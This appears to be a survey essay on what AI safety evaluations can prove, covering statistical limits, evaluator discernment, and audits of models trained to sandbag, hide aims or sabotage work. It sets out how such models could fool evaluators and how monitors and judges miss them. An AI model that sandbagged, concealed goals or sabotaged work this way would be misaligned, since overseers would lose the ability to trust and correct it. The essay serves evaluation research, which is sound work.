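Even independent trials measure the failure rate only for the kind of input the evaluator used. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how much the benchmarks differ from real attacks.

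Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, models the problem with a system whose failures depend on a condition that is rare in testing and common in use. One of his examples is a self-driving car that engineers have tested with very little snow and that someone then buys in a snowy region. The model has four quantities:

- *ε* is the probability that a test input meets the condition (in the example, that a test drive has snow).
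- *δ* is the probability that an input in real use meets it.
- *L* is how much worse the average outcome is when the condition holds, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- *m* is the number of tests.

The evaluator sees the results of *m* random tests and estimates the system's risk, meaning its average loss in use. Srivastava proves that for any method of estimation, there is a system for which the expected error is at least

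(*δL*/4)(1 − *ε*)<sup>*m*</sup>.

To see why, compare a safe car with one that behaves identically except in snow. With probability (1 − *ε*)<sup>*m*</sup> no test drive has snow, and the evaluator then sees the same results for both cars and has to give both the same estimate. But their true risks differ by *δL*, so the estimate must be wrong by at least *δL*/2 for one of them. (This argument gives a bound twice as high as Srivastava's, whose proof is less economical.)

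Suppose one test drive in 100,000 has snow (*ε* = 0.00001), a fifth of real drives do (*δ* = 0.2), and the unsafe car always crashes in snow and never otherwise (*L* = 1). After *m* = 10,000 test drives, (1 − *ε*)<sup>*m*</sup> is still about 0.905, so the expected error is at least 0.05 × 0.905, or about 0.045, which is large when the true risk is either 0 or 0.2. By the rule of three, it takes about 300,000 test drives to have a 95% chance of meeting snow even once.

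More tests eventually solve this problem. At 300,000 drives, Srivastava's bound falls to about 0.0025. But if the engineers test only where it never snows, *ε* is zero and the bound stays at 0.05 however many drives they add. More testing also doesn't help if the scoring rule fails to recognise the harm, and adding prompts from the same few templates soon stops helping.

An engineer who thinks of snow can test the car in snow, so the hard cases are conditions that nobody has thought of. Srivastava has a second theorem for evaluators who choose each test based on earlier results. In this theorem, the dangerous inputs are scattered at random, so no choice of test is better than a guess, and the expected error is at least (*εL*/4)(1 − *mε*). With the numbers above, this bound is only about 0.000002, because dangerous inputs scattered at random are, on average, as rare in use as in testing. To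 show that such evaluators can still make a large error, Srivastava relies on the cryptographic assumptions mentioned in the previous section.

Srivastava acknowledges that these are worst cases, and they don't show that ordinary trained models hide such conditions. The proofs also assume that the unsafe system gives no warning outside the condition, but a car that fails in snow might already have trouble in sleet.

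### Learning more from each test

If the failures are merely rare, an evaluator can look for them where they are most likely and then correct for having done so. Angell and colleagues do this with importance sampling, for one request at a time:

1. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations that pushes it towards harmful answers.
2. They sample answers from the unsafe version, where harmful ones are common.
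3. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the version they sampled from. An answer that the unsafe version gives 1,000 times as often therefore counts as a thousandth of a failure.

The method matched plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. But it requires access to the model's internals, and it measures the risk of only one wording of a request. Innocent rewordings changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

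Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare behaviour using only the model's replies. They keep the prompts that produce the most severe results, generate similar prompts whose results are at least as severe, and repeat. If each round keeps the worst tenth, three rounds reach behaviour with a probability of about 1 in 1,000. They calculate this small probability by multiplying larger ones that are easy to measure. With as few as 200 prompts, they estimated the probability of extremely long answers from 12 models. But the prompts are artificial sequences of word fragments, and they caution that the probabilities are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

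Ordinary red-teaming doesn't track probabilities as it searches, so it can find a failure but can't measure its rate. A failed search can still be strong evidence of safety. Suppose a red team breaks 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, one failed attempt is then as strong evidence as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. The laboratory has to measure the 90% on a model known to have the dangerous capability, and almost none report such a figure. If the new model hides the capability better than that one, the failed attempt is weaker evidence.

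Extrapolation is another way to use a small test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure the probability that each test query produces the harmful behaviour, even if it never does so during the test. They then track how the largest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. Suppose the largest is about 0.0001 among 100 queries and 0.001 among 1,000. Its negative logarithm, −ln *p*, has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. The method assumes that it will fall by another quarter each time the number of queries grows tenfold, so the largest probability would be about 0.6% among 10,000 queries and 2% among 100,000. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit this trend to the ten highest probabilities.

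The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all their forecasts of the worst query, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time.

This goes beyond the rule of three because a probability of 0.001 contains more information than a pass. But the evaluator has to assume that the trend continues, which Jones and colleagues checked only for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test. They also assume that test and real queries come from the same distribution, since the ten worst results from drives on dry roads would not predict what happens in snow.

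### Testing on what people really do

Srivastava suggests using a probe, a program that reads a network's internal activations and reports whether the dangerous condition holds. Suppose the probe flags 90% of the inputs that meet the condition and 10% of those that don't. If it flags 26% of the inputs in real use, the condition holds for 20% of them, since 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26%. But someone must first measure the probe's accuracy, which requires examples of the condition, and the evaluator also needs inputs from real use. An evaluator who has those inputs could also run the system on them and score the results directly.

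Srivastava also gives a formula for how many samples are enough to estimate the overall risk with a probe. The proof treats every test as evidence of how bad outcomes are when the condition holds, but hardly any test meets the condition, so the formula is unreliable in the case that matters most.

OpenAI has tried testing models on real inputs before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past ChatGPT conversations from users who had allowed this use, had a new model write the next reply, and used an AI grader to predict how often the model would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they applied the same grader to the model's real conversations. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the real rate.

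For GPT-5.4, however, the method did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It did beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In the worst case, it predicted that the model would use its browser as a calculator while pretending to search the web in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and the real software environment, which engineers may be able to remove. Changes in what users asked would have caused errors of at most a factor of about 2.5. The researchers also point out that old conversations may not bring out failures that depend on tools or abilities the previous model lacked.

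Real inputs do not make rare failures easier to find. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including one.

Monitoring after release covers real inputs in very large numbers. A billion uses without a failure would bring the upper limit down to 3 in a billion, provided that the monitor recognises failures and people keep using the system in the same way. But the monitor detects a failure only after it has happened, which is acceptable for a wrong answer but not for a catastrophe. Jones and colleagues propose also monitoring the largest probabilities of failure, and using their trend to forecast how much longer a deployment can continue at low risk. That could give a warning before the first failure, but only if the probability of failure rises gradually.

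## What an evaluator can tell apart, and why absence is hard to show

More tests do not help an evaluator that cannot recognise a failure. Mahran's theory of evaluation, from October 2026, starts from this point and describes every agent, whether evaluator or examinee, by the inputs that agent cannot tell apart.

### Agents as partitions

In the theory, an agent forms an internal impression, called a percept, of each input, which can be a prompt, a program or a worked solution to a problem. The agent chooses its reply from the percept alone, so it has to reply in the same way to any two inputs that give the same percept. We can therefore sort all possible inputs into groups, called cells, so that the agent can tell two inputs apart only if they are in different cells. This sorting is called the agent's partition.

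Anything an agent works out from its percepts, including a verdict, is the same throughout a cell. A judge that cannot tell a correct proof from a subtly wrong one must give both the same grade, however much computing power it has.

Agent B is at least as discerning as agent A if B can tell apart every pair of inputs that A can. Each of B's cells then lies inside one of A's, and mathematicians say that B's partition refines A's.

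We can define the agent as the bare model or as the model together with its prompt, tools and scaffolding. Under the first definition, a new prompt or the output of a tool is another input. Under the second, changing the prompt, tools or scaffolding gives a different agent, which may have a different partition. Fine-tuning gives a different agent under both definitions.

### The echo test

In what Mahran calls the echo test, A sends B an input, and B passes if A cannot tell the reply apart from that input. B can pass by returning anything in the same cell of A's partition as the input. The test requires that A can perceive replies in the same way as inputs, which is natural for text, and that every cell of A's partition contains something B could send.

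The first theorem is that if B is at least as discerning as A, then B can pass on every input and look exactly like A's equal:

1. Each of B's cells lies inside one of A's, so B's percept determines which of A's cells the input is in.
2. For each of A's cells, B picks one standard reply from that cell.
3. B answers every input with the standard reply for its cell. A cannot tell this reply from what it sent, so B passes.

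An agent with exactly A's partition could follow the same rule and send the same replies, so A cannot discover that B perceives more.

The second theorem is that if B confuses two inputs that A can tell apart, B fails on at least one of them. B has to send the same reply to both, but A puts the inputs in different cells, and a single reply can be in only one of those. If A tests both inputs, it will see a failure.

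So if A tests every input, B can pass every test exactly when B is at least as discerning as A. A pass sets a lower bound on B's discernment, because B can't act on a distinction it doesn't perceive. It sets no upper bound, because B could perceive many further distinctions and ignore them, giving the same replies as an examinee that perceives none of them.

A cleverer test would not give A a ceiling on B's discernment either. A can grade a test only if the same replies are acceptable for any two inputs A cannot tell apart. If every input on such a test has some acceptable reply, B can work out which of A's cells the input is in and give a reply that is acceptable there. A therefore learns no more about B's discernment from a pass on this test than from a pass on the echo test. A can raise the floor only by becoming more discerning.

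### A judge that reads only the final answer

Mahran illustrates this with 20 worked solutions, one for each combination of valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9. The judge reads only the final answer, so its partition has ten cells, each containing a valid and a flawed solution with the same answer. No rubric based only on final answers can separate the two, however detailed it is.

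Suppose four examinees take the echo test, and each replies with a valid solution that ends in the answer it perceived.

| Examinee | What it can tell apart | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full reader | All 20 solutions | Passes on all 20 |
| Answer reader | The ten final answers | Passes on all 20 |
| Answer reader that misreads 8 as 3 | Nine final answers | Fails on the two solutions ending in 8 |
| Full reader that misreads 8 as 3 | Nine final answers, and valid from flawed reasoning | Fails on the two solutions ending in 8 |

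The full reader and the answer reader send identical replies, so the judge cannot tell that only one of them follows the reasoning. The same is true of the two examinees that misread 8.

Now suppose the full reader is hiding its ability on purpose, and a laboratory treats failure on this test as a sign of sandbagging. The laboratory will flag the two examinees that honestly misread a digit and clear the one that is hiding its ability. Anyone testing a method for detecting concealment should therefore also run it on honestly weak models that score at the same level. Otherwise, a method that only detects low scores may seem to work.

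With a second judge who reads only the reasoning, the two judges together could tell all 20 solutions apart. A full reader could then prove its ability by answering flawed solutions with flawed ones. But if it kept sending valid solutions, it would fail on the ten flawed inputs, just as the answer reader does. So the two judges still could not tell a model that hides an ability from one that lacks it.

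### What a failure shows

A cooperative examinee is one that passes whenever it can. If it fails the echo test, it confuses some pair of inputs that the evaluator can tell apart. Failure shows nothing about the limits of an examinee that may not be cooperating.

The first theorem also applies when a model imitates an agent that is not the evaluator's equal. If a model is at least as discerning as another agent, it can in principle reproduce that agent's behaviour exactly, and no evaluator that sees only behaviour can then tell the two apart. Such an evaluator, at any level, therefore cannot settle whether a model lacks an ability unless it can assume that the model is cooperating. Mahran concludes that a safety case has to make this assumption if it argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability.

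Inexact imitation is easier to detect, but only on an input where the imitator's reply differs from the weaker agent's in a way the evaluator can perceive. Even then, the evaluator learns only that the examinee is not that particular weaker agent. The examinee's behaviour could still match how another weaker agent would honestly behave.

Asking the model what it can tell apart doesn't solve the problem. A test can refute a model's false claim that it can tell two inputs apart. But if the model falsely claims to confuse them and behaves accordingly, no behavioural test will refute the claim. Even an honest model can't report its blind spots from its own percepts, because two inputs that it confuses look to it like the same input seen twice.

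Looking inside the model helps more, because a probe that reads a network's activations can tell apart inputs to which the model gives identical replies. If the probe's output differs between two inputs, the model represents them differently. If the output is the same, the model may still represent them differently in ways the probe misses. A finer probe can detect more of these differences, but identical outputs prove there is no difference only if the probe loses none of the information it reads, and then only for the part of the network it reads.

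### What the theory leaves out

The theory concerns distinctions, which are necessary for competence but not sufficient. If two questions have no correct answer in common, a model must tell them apart to get both right, but it could still tell them apart and get both wrong. A program that copies its input back distinguishes every input from every other, so it passes every echo test, but it can't add two numbers.

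This restriction matters a great deal for language models, because a model that can repeat its prompt word for word can already tell any two different prompts apart. It cannot fail the echo test for lack of discernment, so passing establishes very little. Mahran accepts that such a model's wrong answers are failures of competence, which the theory does not measure. The second theorem therefore has little practical use for these models, and the first, about imitation, is more relevant.

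But the first theorem shows only that a suitable rule for replying exists, not that a model could find or compute it. To pass as A's equal, B has to know which inputs A confuses, and to pass as a particular weaker agent, it has to predict that agent's replies. A chess champion imitating a particular beginner move for move would have to predict each blunder. The theorem is about perfect imitation, and whether any real model imitates another agent well enough to fool a real evaluator is an empirical question.

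The theory also assumes that the same input always gets the same reply. This rules out examinees that remember earlier tests. It also rules out those that reply at random, unless the evaluator can fix the random seed and count it as part of the input. If the seed isn't fixed, a less discerning examinee might pass by luck. Suppose it confuses two inputs, and its reply to the first lands in the right cell with probability *λ*. Its reply to the second then lands in the right cell with probability at most 1 − *λ*, so it passes both with probability at most *λ*(1 − *λ*), which is never more than a quarter. Testing each input *m* times lowers this limit to 4<sup>−*m*</sup>, which is less than one in a thousand for *m* = 5.

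Real perception is also a matter of degree, whereas in the theory an agent either separates two inputs or doesn't. Nobody can test every input, and the theory gives no estimate of how many tests it takes to find a pair that the examinee confuses.

### Evaluators that cannot be ranked

The judge who reads answers sorts the 20 solutions into ten cells, and the judge who reads reasoning sorts them into two. Despite using more cells, the first judge isn't at least as discerning as the second, because the first can't tell a valid solution from a flawed one with the same answer. Neither partition refines the other, so refinement is only a partial order, whereas the axiom systems that mathematicians use seem to be linearly ordered.

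*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) classifies the evaluators for one benchmark of AI agents by the information they can access. The benchmark's own scorer has the correct final state and a list of required actions. An AI judge has the transcript and a log of the agent's tool calls, but no answer key. So the judge might detect a false statement that left the final state unchanged, while the scorer might detect a wrong final state that looked right in the transcript.

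Rankings of AI judges by their scores are unstable too. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found that no judge was best on all their datasets. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) report that one judge came fifth out of 21 on one benchmark and twentieth on another. This is only indirect evidence about partitions, since some judges' scores were so close that small differences changed their ranks a lot.

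### Blackwell's theorem

Most tests give uncertain results, so we also need to compare evaluators whose verdicts are only probably right. The statistician David Blackwell studied this problem in the early 1950s. An experiment, in his sense, produces a result whose probabilities depend on an unknown state of the world, such as whether a model has a dangerous flaw. One can compare two experiments in two ways:

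- By usefulness: the first experiment is at least as informative if, for every decision problem, someone who sees its result can do at least as well as someone who sees the result of the second.
- By imitation: the second experiment is a "garbling" of the first if someone who sees only the first result can reproduce the second by altering it at random, without knowing the state of the world.

The theorem is that these comparisons always agree. Blackwell proved in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) that a garbled experiment is never more useful than the original, and that the converse holds when there are only two possible states. He gave a general proof in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) and credited Sherman and Stein with the case of finitely many outcomes.

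One half of the theorem is easy to prove. Someone who sees the first experiment's result can garble it and then do whatever they would have done with the second experiment's result, so the first experiment must be at least as useful.

*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) uses a geometric argument for the other half. Suppose each available action is to name one of the second experiment's possible results. Every rule for acting on the first experiment gives a table of probabilities, one for each action in each state. These tables form a convex set, because one can mix two rules by tossing a coin. If the second experiment is not a garbling of the first, its table of result probabilities lies outside this set, so a hyperplane separates that table from the set. The hyperplane's coefficients are the payoffs of a decision problem in which the second experiment is more useful.

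Mahran's first theorem is a similar result for partitions. B merges its own cells to imitate an equivalent of A, and this merging is garbling without randomness.

Many pairs of experiments are incomparable under Blackwell's order. Suppose half of all models have a dangerous flaw, and a laboratory can run one of two tests:

- Test P flags half of the flawed models and none of the safe ones.
- Test Q flags all of the flawed models and half of the safe ones.

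Both tests are right 75% of the time. The laboratory must release or delay each model, and the average loss per model depends on whether a wrong release or a wrong delay is worse.

| | Releasing a flawed model costs 100, delaying a safe one costs 1 | Releasing a flawed model costs 1, delaying a safe one costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Test P | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Test Q | 0.25 | 0.5 |

When wrongly releasing a model is the more serious mistake, P is useless because a third of the models it doesn't flag are flawed, so the laboratory has to delay everything. If it uses Q instead, it can release every model that isn't flagged. When wrongly delaying a model is the more serious mistake, Q is useless and P helps. *Lower Bounds for Prior Independent Algorithms* (2021) points out that if two decision problems rank two sources of information in opposite orders, neither source can be a garbling of the other.

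If passing either test counts as a certificate of safety, Q is sound but incomplete, and P is complete but unsound. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this difference. Ranking tests by accuracy would put a third test that made the same kind of errors as P, but was slightly more accurate, above Q, although a laboratory worried about catastrophe should prefer Q.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) makes the same point about medical classification, where which source of information is more useful can depend on the threshold at which doctors intervene. To make comparisons easier, *Weighted Garbling* (2024) proposes a more permissive order, suited to cases in which someone can repeat an experiment many times before deciding. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests comparing language models' internal representations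 by Blackwell's order instead of benchmark scores, but this would first require a practical way to test whether one representation is a garbling of another.

### When another evaluator helps

Evaluators that cannot be ranked can still combine what they observe. A new evaluator adds something to a group exactly when it tells apart some pair that no current member does. The judge of answers and the judge of reasoning each add something to the other, so together they tell apart more pairs than either does alone. The best way to improve a panel may therefore be to add a judge that is weaker overall but notices something different.

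If a laboratory runs two independent experiments and replaces each with one that is at least as informative in Blackwell's order, the new pair is also at least as informative as the old one.

But the members of a group must pool their observations, and majority voting can lose this advantage. Suppose two judges who read only answers and one who reads only reasoning each vote on whether a reply matches the input. The first two always vote alike, so the third judge's vote never changes the result. Requiring all three to accept the reply would use everything they see.

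Adding copies of the same judge also doesn't make new distinctions possible. Voting among the copies can cancel out random errors, which the partition theory doesn't model, but it can't correct errors they share. In one experiment by Yang and colleagues, using five votes from the same model instead of one raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

### Capability relative to a class of evaluators

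*Pseudointelligence* (Murty, Paradise and Sharma, 2023) argues that a claim about a model's capability is meaningful only if it names the evaluators. The argument draws on pseudorandomness. A coin toss is random enough if the person calling it can only watch the coin, but not if they have sensors that measure the throw and a computer that predicts how the coin will land. Computer scientists therefore call a source pseudorandom relative to a class of observers if none of them can tell it from true randomness much better than by guessing.

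Murty and colleagues replace true randomness with a true capability, which they define as a probability distribution over questions and acceptable answers. An evaluator asks a black box a series of questions, choosing each based on earlier replies, and then accepts or rejects the box. How well the evaluator distinguishes a model from the capability is measured by the difference between its probability of accepting the model and its probability of accepting a box that gives the true answers.

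The definition involves two training methods. One produces a model from samples of a capability, and the other produces an evaluator from separate samples. The first method is pseudointelligent relative to the second if, for every capability in some class, the evaluator very probably cannot distinguish the model from the capability by more than a chosen margin.

A fixed benchmark is a weak evaluator by this standard. It contains only a set list of questions and answers, so a model that has learned a shortcut can pass it. A model that judges itself is also a weak evaluator, because it makes the same mistakes when judging as when answering. Murty and colleagues hold that self-evaluation cannot support a claim of intelligence if the evaluator derives directly from the trained model. They also want evaluators' resources to grow with those of models. These resources include samples, the range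 of evaluators that training could produce, and computing power for training and questioning, so strength is again measured on several scales instead of one.

Pseudointelligence casts doubt on lower bounds as well as upper ones. In the partition theory, an examinee that passes an exhaustive echo test does draw the evaluator's distinctions. But in Murty and colleagues' framework, passing shows only that these evaluators could not tell the model from the real capability, and better evaluators might later be able to.

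But their slogan that intelligence is in the eye of the evaluator goes too far. If a model breaks into a test server, it has broken in no matter who was watching. The evaluator only affects how well that result supports the general claim that the model can break into servers. Their definition also includes a true capability that does not depend on any evaluator. The framework is still mainly a set of definitions, and they leave to future work any proof of how many samples an evaluator needs to keep up with a model.

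### Who certifies the evaluator?

An evaluator is also an agent with a partition. To certify that it can tell apart everything that matters, someone must be able to tell those things apart, which raises the same question about that person or system. With finitely many inputs, this regress has to stop at an agent that separates them all. But according to Mahran, nobody below that level can certify that a given agent has reached it.

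The examinee can't certify its supervisor either. If the supervisor replies differently to two inputs that look the same to the examinee, the examinee learns that the supervisor perceives a difference it doesn't, but it can't check whether the replies are right.

Using AI judges to check other AI judges does little to stop the regress. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of such arrangements, concludes that extra layers have limited value because the models have similar biases and mostly check for consistency. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that a hierarchy of judges with no outside standard can amplify a shared preference, such as one for fluent answers over accurate ones. It recommends comparing judges with human judgements or task-based criteria.

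The regress is less damaging than it looks, because a laboratory needs to know different things about evaluators and the models they examine. It needs an upper bound on what a model can do before it can argue that the model is incapable of harm. To trust an evaluator, it mainly needs to know that the evaluator can tell certain things apart, and tests can establish that.

The person who runs such a test does not need to be able to perceive the difference, as long as they know about it some other way. A programmer who inserts a security flaw into one of two copies of a program knows which copy is flawed, even if they could never have found the flaw themselves. If a judge repeatedly identifies the flawed copy when the copies arrive in random order, it can tell them apart. The regress then stops at the programmer's record of what they changed, but only for the kinds of flaw that somebody thought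 to insert. Inserted flaws may also be easier to spot than natural ones.

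## Experiments in which the right answer was known

Researchers can test evaluators of AI models by giving a model an ability that it does not normally show, or an aim that it does not mention, and asking other people or AI systems to find it. Because the researchers know what they planted, they can count how often the evaluators miss it. If they also include models with nothing planted in them, they can count false alarms.

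### Recovering planted abilities

In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues made "locked" models, which do badly at a task until their makers unlock them. Unlocking a model shows its full ability, so the makers know what an evaluator should find. According to Mahran's summary, fine-tuning a locked model on a few good demonstrations often recovered the ability.

Felix Hofstätter and colleagues found in 2025 that the method needed to recover an ability depends on the task. Mahran reports that prompts were enough on multiple-choice questions, but with one type of model, only fine-tuning worked on a programming task. An evaluator who had tried only prompts would have wrongly concluded that this model could not write the programs.

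In 2025, Cameron Tice and colleagues added random noise to models' weights. This normally makes a model perform worse, but when a model was underperforming on purpose, its score often rose, probably because the noise disrupted the underperformance before it destroyed the ability. In the simplest version of the experiment, the researchers instructed models to do badly, and the rise was statistically significant in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. They warned that the effect might be weaker on harder tasks.

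In these studies, the people testing the methods mostly knew which models were underperforming. Real evaluators don't, and they also have to avoid falsely flagging honest models.

### A game with five models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a test, run mainly by the UK AI Security Institute, in which the evaluators did not know the answer. A red team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging on at least one benchmark. A blue team of three or four people had to identify the sandbagging models. The blue team had the complete models, the transcripts of their tests and a small model that it knew to be honest. In the first phase it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes. In the second phase it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models.

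The blue team gave these probabilities that each model was sandbagging:

| Model | What it really was | Before training access | After training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on one task | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

After the first phase, the blue team was right only about Oak, which it suspected, and it was confident that Cedar was the only model fit for release. Access to training let it catch Cedar and clear Maple, but it stopped suspecting Oak. It ended up right about two of the five models, with false alarms on two of the three harmless ones.

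The game shows that skilled people with plenty of access can be confidently wrong, but five models are too few to show that the blue team's methods were worse than guessing. Someone who tossed a coin for each model would get at most one right 19% of the time. The exact percentages also mean little, because the rules rewarded extreme answers and the team probably exaggerated.

Reading transcripts produced many of the false alarms. An AI agent that compared transcripts described Baobab's mistakes as deliberate nonsense and found it suspicious that the model's accuracy was so close to 50%. Yew was in effect a copy of the honest model the team already had for comparison. The team suspected Yew anyway, because they expected a more capable model and Yew kept repeating commands that had failed.

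Prompts were little better. Some harmless models improved more than Cedar did, even with prompts unrelated to the task, such as Bible verses. But an 8-point improvement from prompting did lead the team to suspect Oak on the right task.

The team had trained probes to separate honest from dishonest statements. The probes correctly gave high readings for Cedar on many tasks, but the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. It had some reason for caution, since the probes also gave high readings for Maple and failed to separate Oak's sandbagging from its full performance. The false alarm about Maple disappeared after the game, when the researchers compared Maple's readings with those from a larger and more varied set of ordinary conversations.

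The most effective method was to fine-tune a model on one correct demonstration from a benchmark and check how far its score on that benchmark rose. Cedar's scores rose above the level it reached when unlocked. The team ran out of time before it could train Oak on the benchmark where it was sandbagging, and training Oak on other tasks did not change its score there. When the team trained Oak on that benchmark after the game, its score rose by about 35 percentage points.

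Even this method could not cleanly separate the two kinds of model. One demonstration raised Baobab's score on a science test by 10 points, and the honest comparison model gained 10 points on a reasoning test. Most models became almost perfect at noughts and crosses because the computer opponent always played the same way and the demonstration contained a winning or drawing sequence of moves. Training the models not to refuse harmful requests, which had recovered abilities in earlier studies, didn't help with any of the five.

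Taylor and colleagues also tried a version of the noise method. On tasks where a model was sandbagging, its best score with noise averaged 1.09 times its normal score, compared with 1.04 on tasks where it performed well. The difference was statistically significant but too small to show whether a given model was sandbagging.

A laboratory that needs an upper bound on a model's capability may not need to identify sandbagging. It can train the model on the task and measure the new score without deciding whether the old score was low on purpose. Taylor and colleagues recommend this for now. The new score may overstate what the model was holding back, as it did for Oak, whose score rose by only 13 points when the researchers unlocked it, but overestimating capability is the safer error. The method requires a correct demonstration of every task that matters, which may be impossible to write for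 open-ended research. A model could also perform well whenever it recognised training and underperform elsewhere, so one demonstration may not be enough for future models.

### Audits for a planted aim

Alignment auditors search for unwanted tendencies without knowing in advance what they are, whereas capability evaluators at least know which ability to look for. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden aim and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the aim, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

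Four teams are too few for a reliable success rate, and a team can't repeat the audit once it knows the answer. AI auditors don't have this problem because each run can start afresh. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, reports how three of them performed:

- An investigator took on the same hidden aim as the human teams. It could talk to the model, use interpretability tools and search the training data. A single run succeeded 13% of the time, often failing because the agent became fixed on an early guess. When another agent combined the findings of many runs, the rate rose to 42%.
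- An evaluation builder wrote tests for a behaviour that researchers had described to it. In 88% of runs its tests separated models with the behaviour from models without it.
- A red-teaming agent looked for anything worrying and brought out 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person then had to review a large number of conversations.

The investigator needed interpretability tools and the ability to search the training data. Its developers had also used this case while improving the agent, so the 42% may overstate how well it would do on an unfamiliar model. The rates come from different tasks, but the evaluation builder may have done so well because it knew what to look for.

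AuditBench is a broader comparison, for which Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring one country's interests. The auditor, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and in most conditions had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran the auditor 16 times on each model with each tool.

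With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another AI model to write many varied openings for the examinee to continue, and gave the agent all the results. The same technique without this additional model gave no improvement, largely because the agent never used it in two thirds of the runs. Tools that examined the models' internals helped with some models but did less well than the best tools that used only the models' replies.

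No tool was best for every behaviour. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent noticed this in only 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the model, but in 8 of 16 with a tool that breaks a network's activity into recognisable features, and in 14 of 16 with another interpretability tool. None of the interpretability tools helped the agent find models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's own researchers. Having the model write the user's side of the conversation exposed that behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one such model and 14 of 16 on another.

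Extra tools sometimes made the agent worse. With one that provided summaries of 50 earlier test conversations, its success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. The agent more often recognised models that defer to mistaken users (41 of 64 runs instead of 17), but less often recognised models that withhold information to protect animals (37 instead of 60). On the type of model hardest to audit, 9 of the 12 tools lowered the success rate, and none raised it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

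By Blackwell's theorem, extra information can't hurt someone who makes the best use of it, since they could ignore it. The agent did not make the best use of it. In runs where it read the summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as with chat alone, and in half of those runs it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries. At other times it had the evidence but drew no conclusion. For example, when a tool pointed to features about competitive programming and its input formats in a model that cheats on programming problems, the agent still asked only general questions about coding. A more capable agent might do better, but more access alone does not guarantee a better audit.

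AuditBench measures only how often the agent misses a planted behaviour. Every model has one, and an agent that guesses wrong nine times still succeeds if its tenth guess is right. The success rates therefore overstate the agent's accuracy, and they don't show how often it would wrongly report a planted behaviour in an ordinary model.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, but did not train them to conceal it. They also included two ordinary, harmless models. An automated auditor held about 2,100 conversations with the models, using about 700 starting instructions. Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to review the results without knowing which models were which.

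He classified all five models correctly. Random guessing would achieve this 3% of the time, but he had also found clear examples of sabotage by all three sabotaging models. He put the probability of sabotage above 97% for each of these and below 50% for each harmless model.

Without him, the automated auditor's report and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The auditor's notes on individual conversations almost always mentioned the sabotage, but this evidence disappeared in averages over thousands of conversations, many of which contained other bad behaviour. Even the harmless models behaved worse than the models Anthropic releases. If they had behaved as well, the average scores would have been enough to identify every saboteur.

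This audit succeeded but still missed things. In a later test, the researchers had a saboteur complete a sentence beginning "The next time I'm deployed", and it stated its plan to sabotage Anthropic. Treutlein and colleagues claim only that their audit can catch a saboteur that makes no effort to hide. They have not shown that it would catch one that recognised the audit and behaved well until it ended.

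### The same answers under different judges

The success rates in these experiments depend on a judge too. In AuditBench, for instance, a language model decides whether one of the agent's guesses matches the planted behaviour. Other experiments test such judges by keeping the examinee's answers fixed and changing only who or what scores them. The researchers may not know the correct score, but any change in the result must come from the scoring.

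Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that an AI judge gives a model higher marks when the model's mistakes resemble the judge's own (*Great models think alike and this undermines AI oversight*, 2025). Mahran explains this with his theory of discrimination, arguing that a judge can't penalise an error it can't tell from a correct answer.

So a judge's reliability depends partly on which model it is judging. A judge that is more accurate than another on average could still be worse at assessing models that share its mistakes. A laboratory that uses its latest model to judge a closely related one may therefore gain less from the judge's greater ability than it expects.

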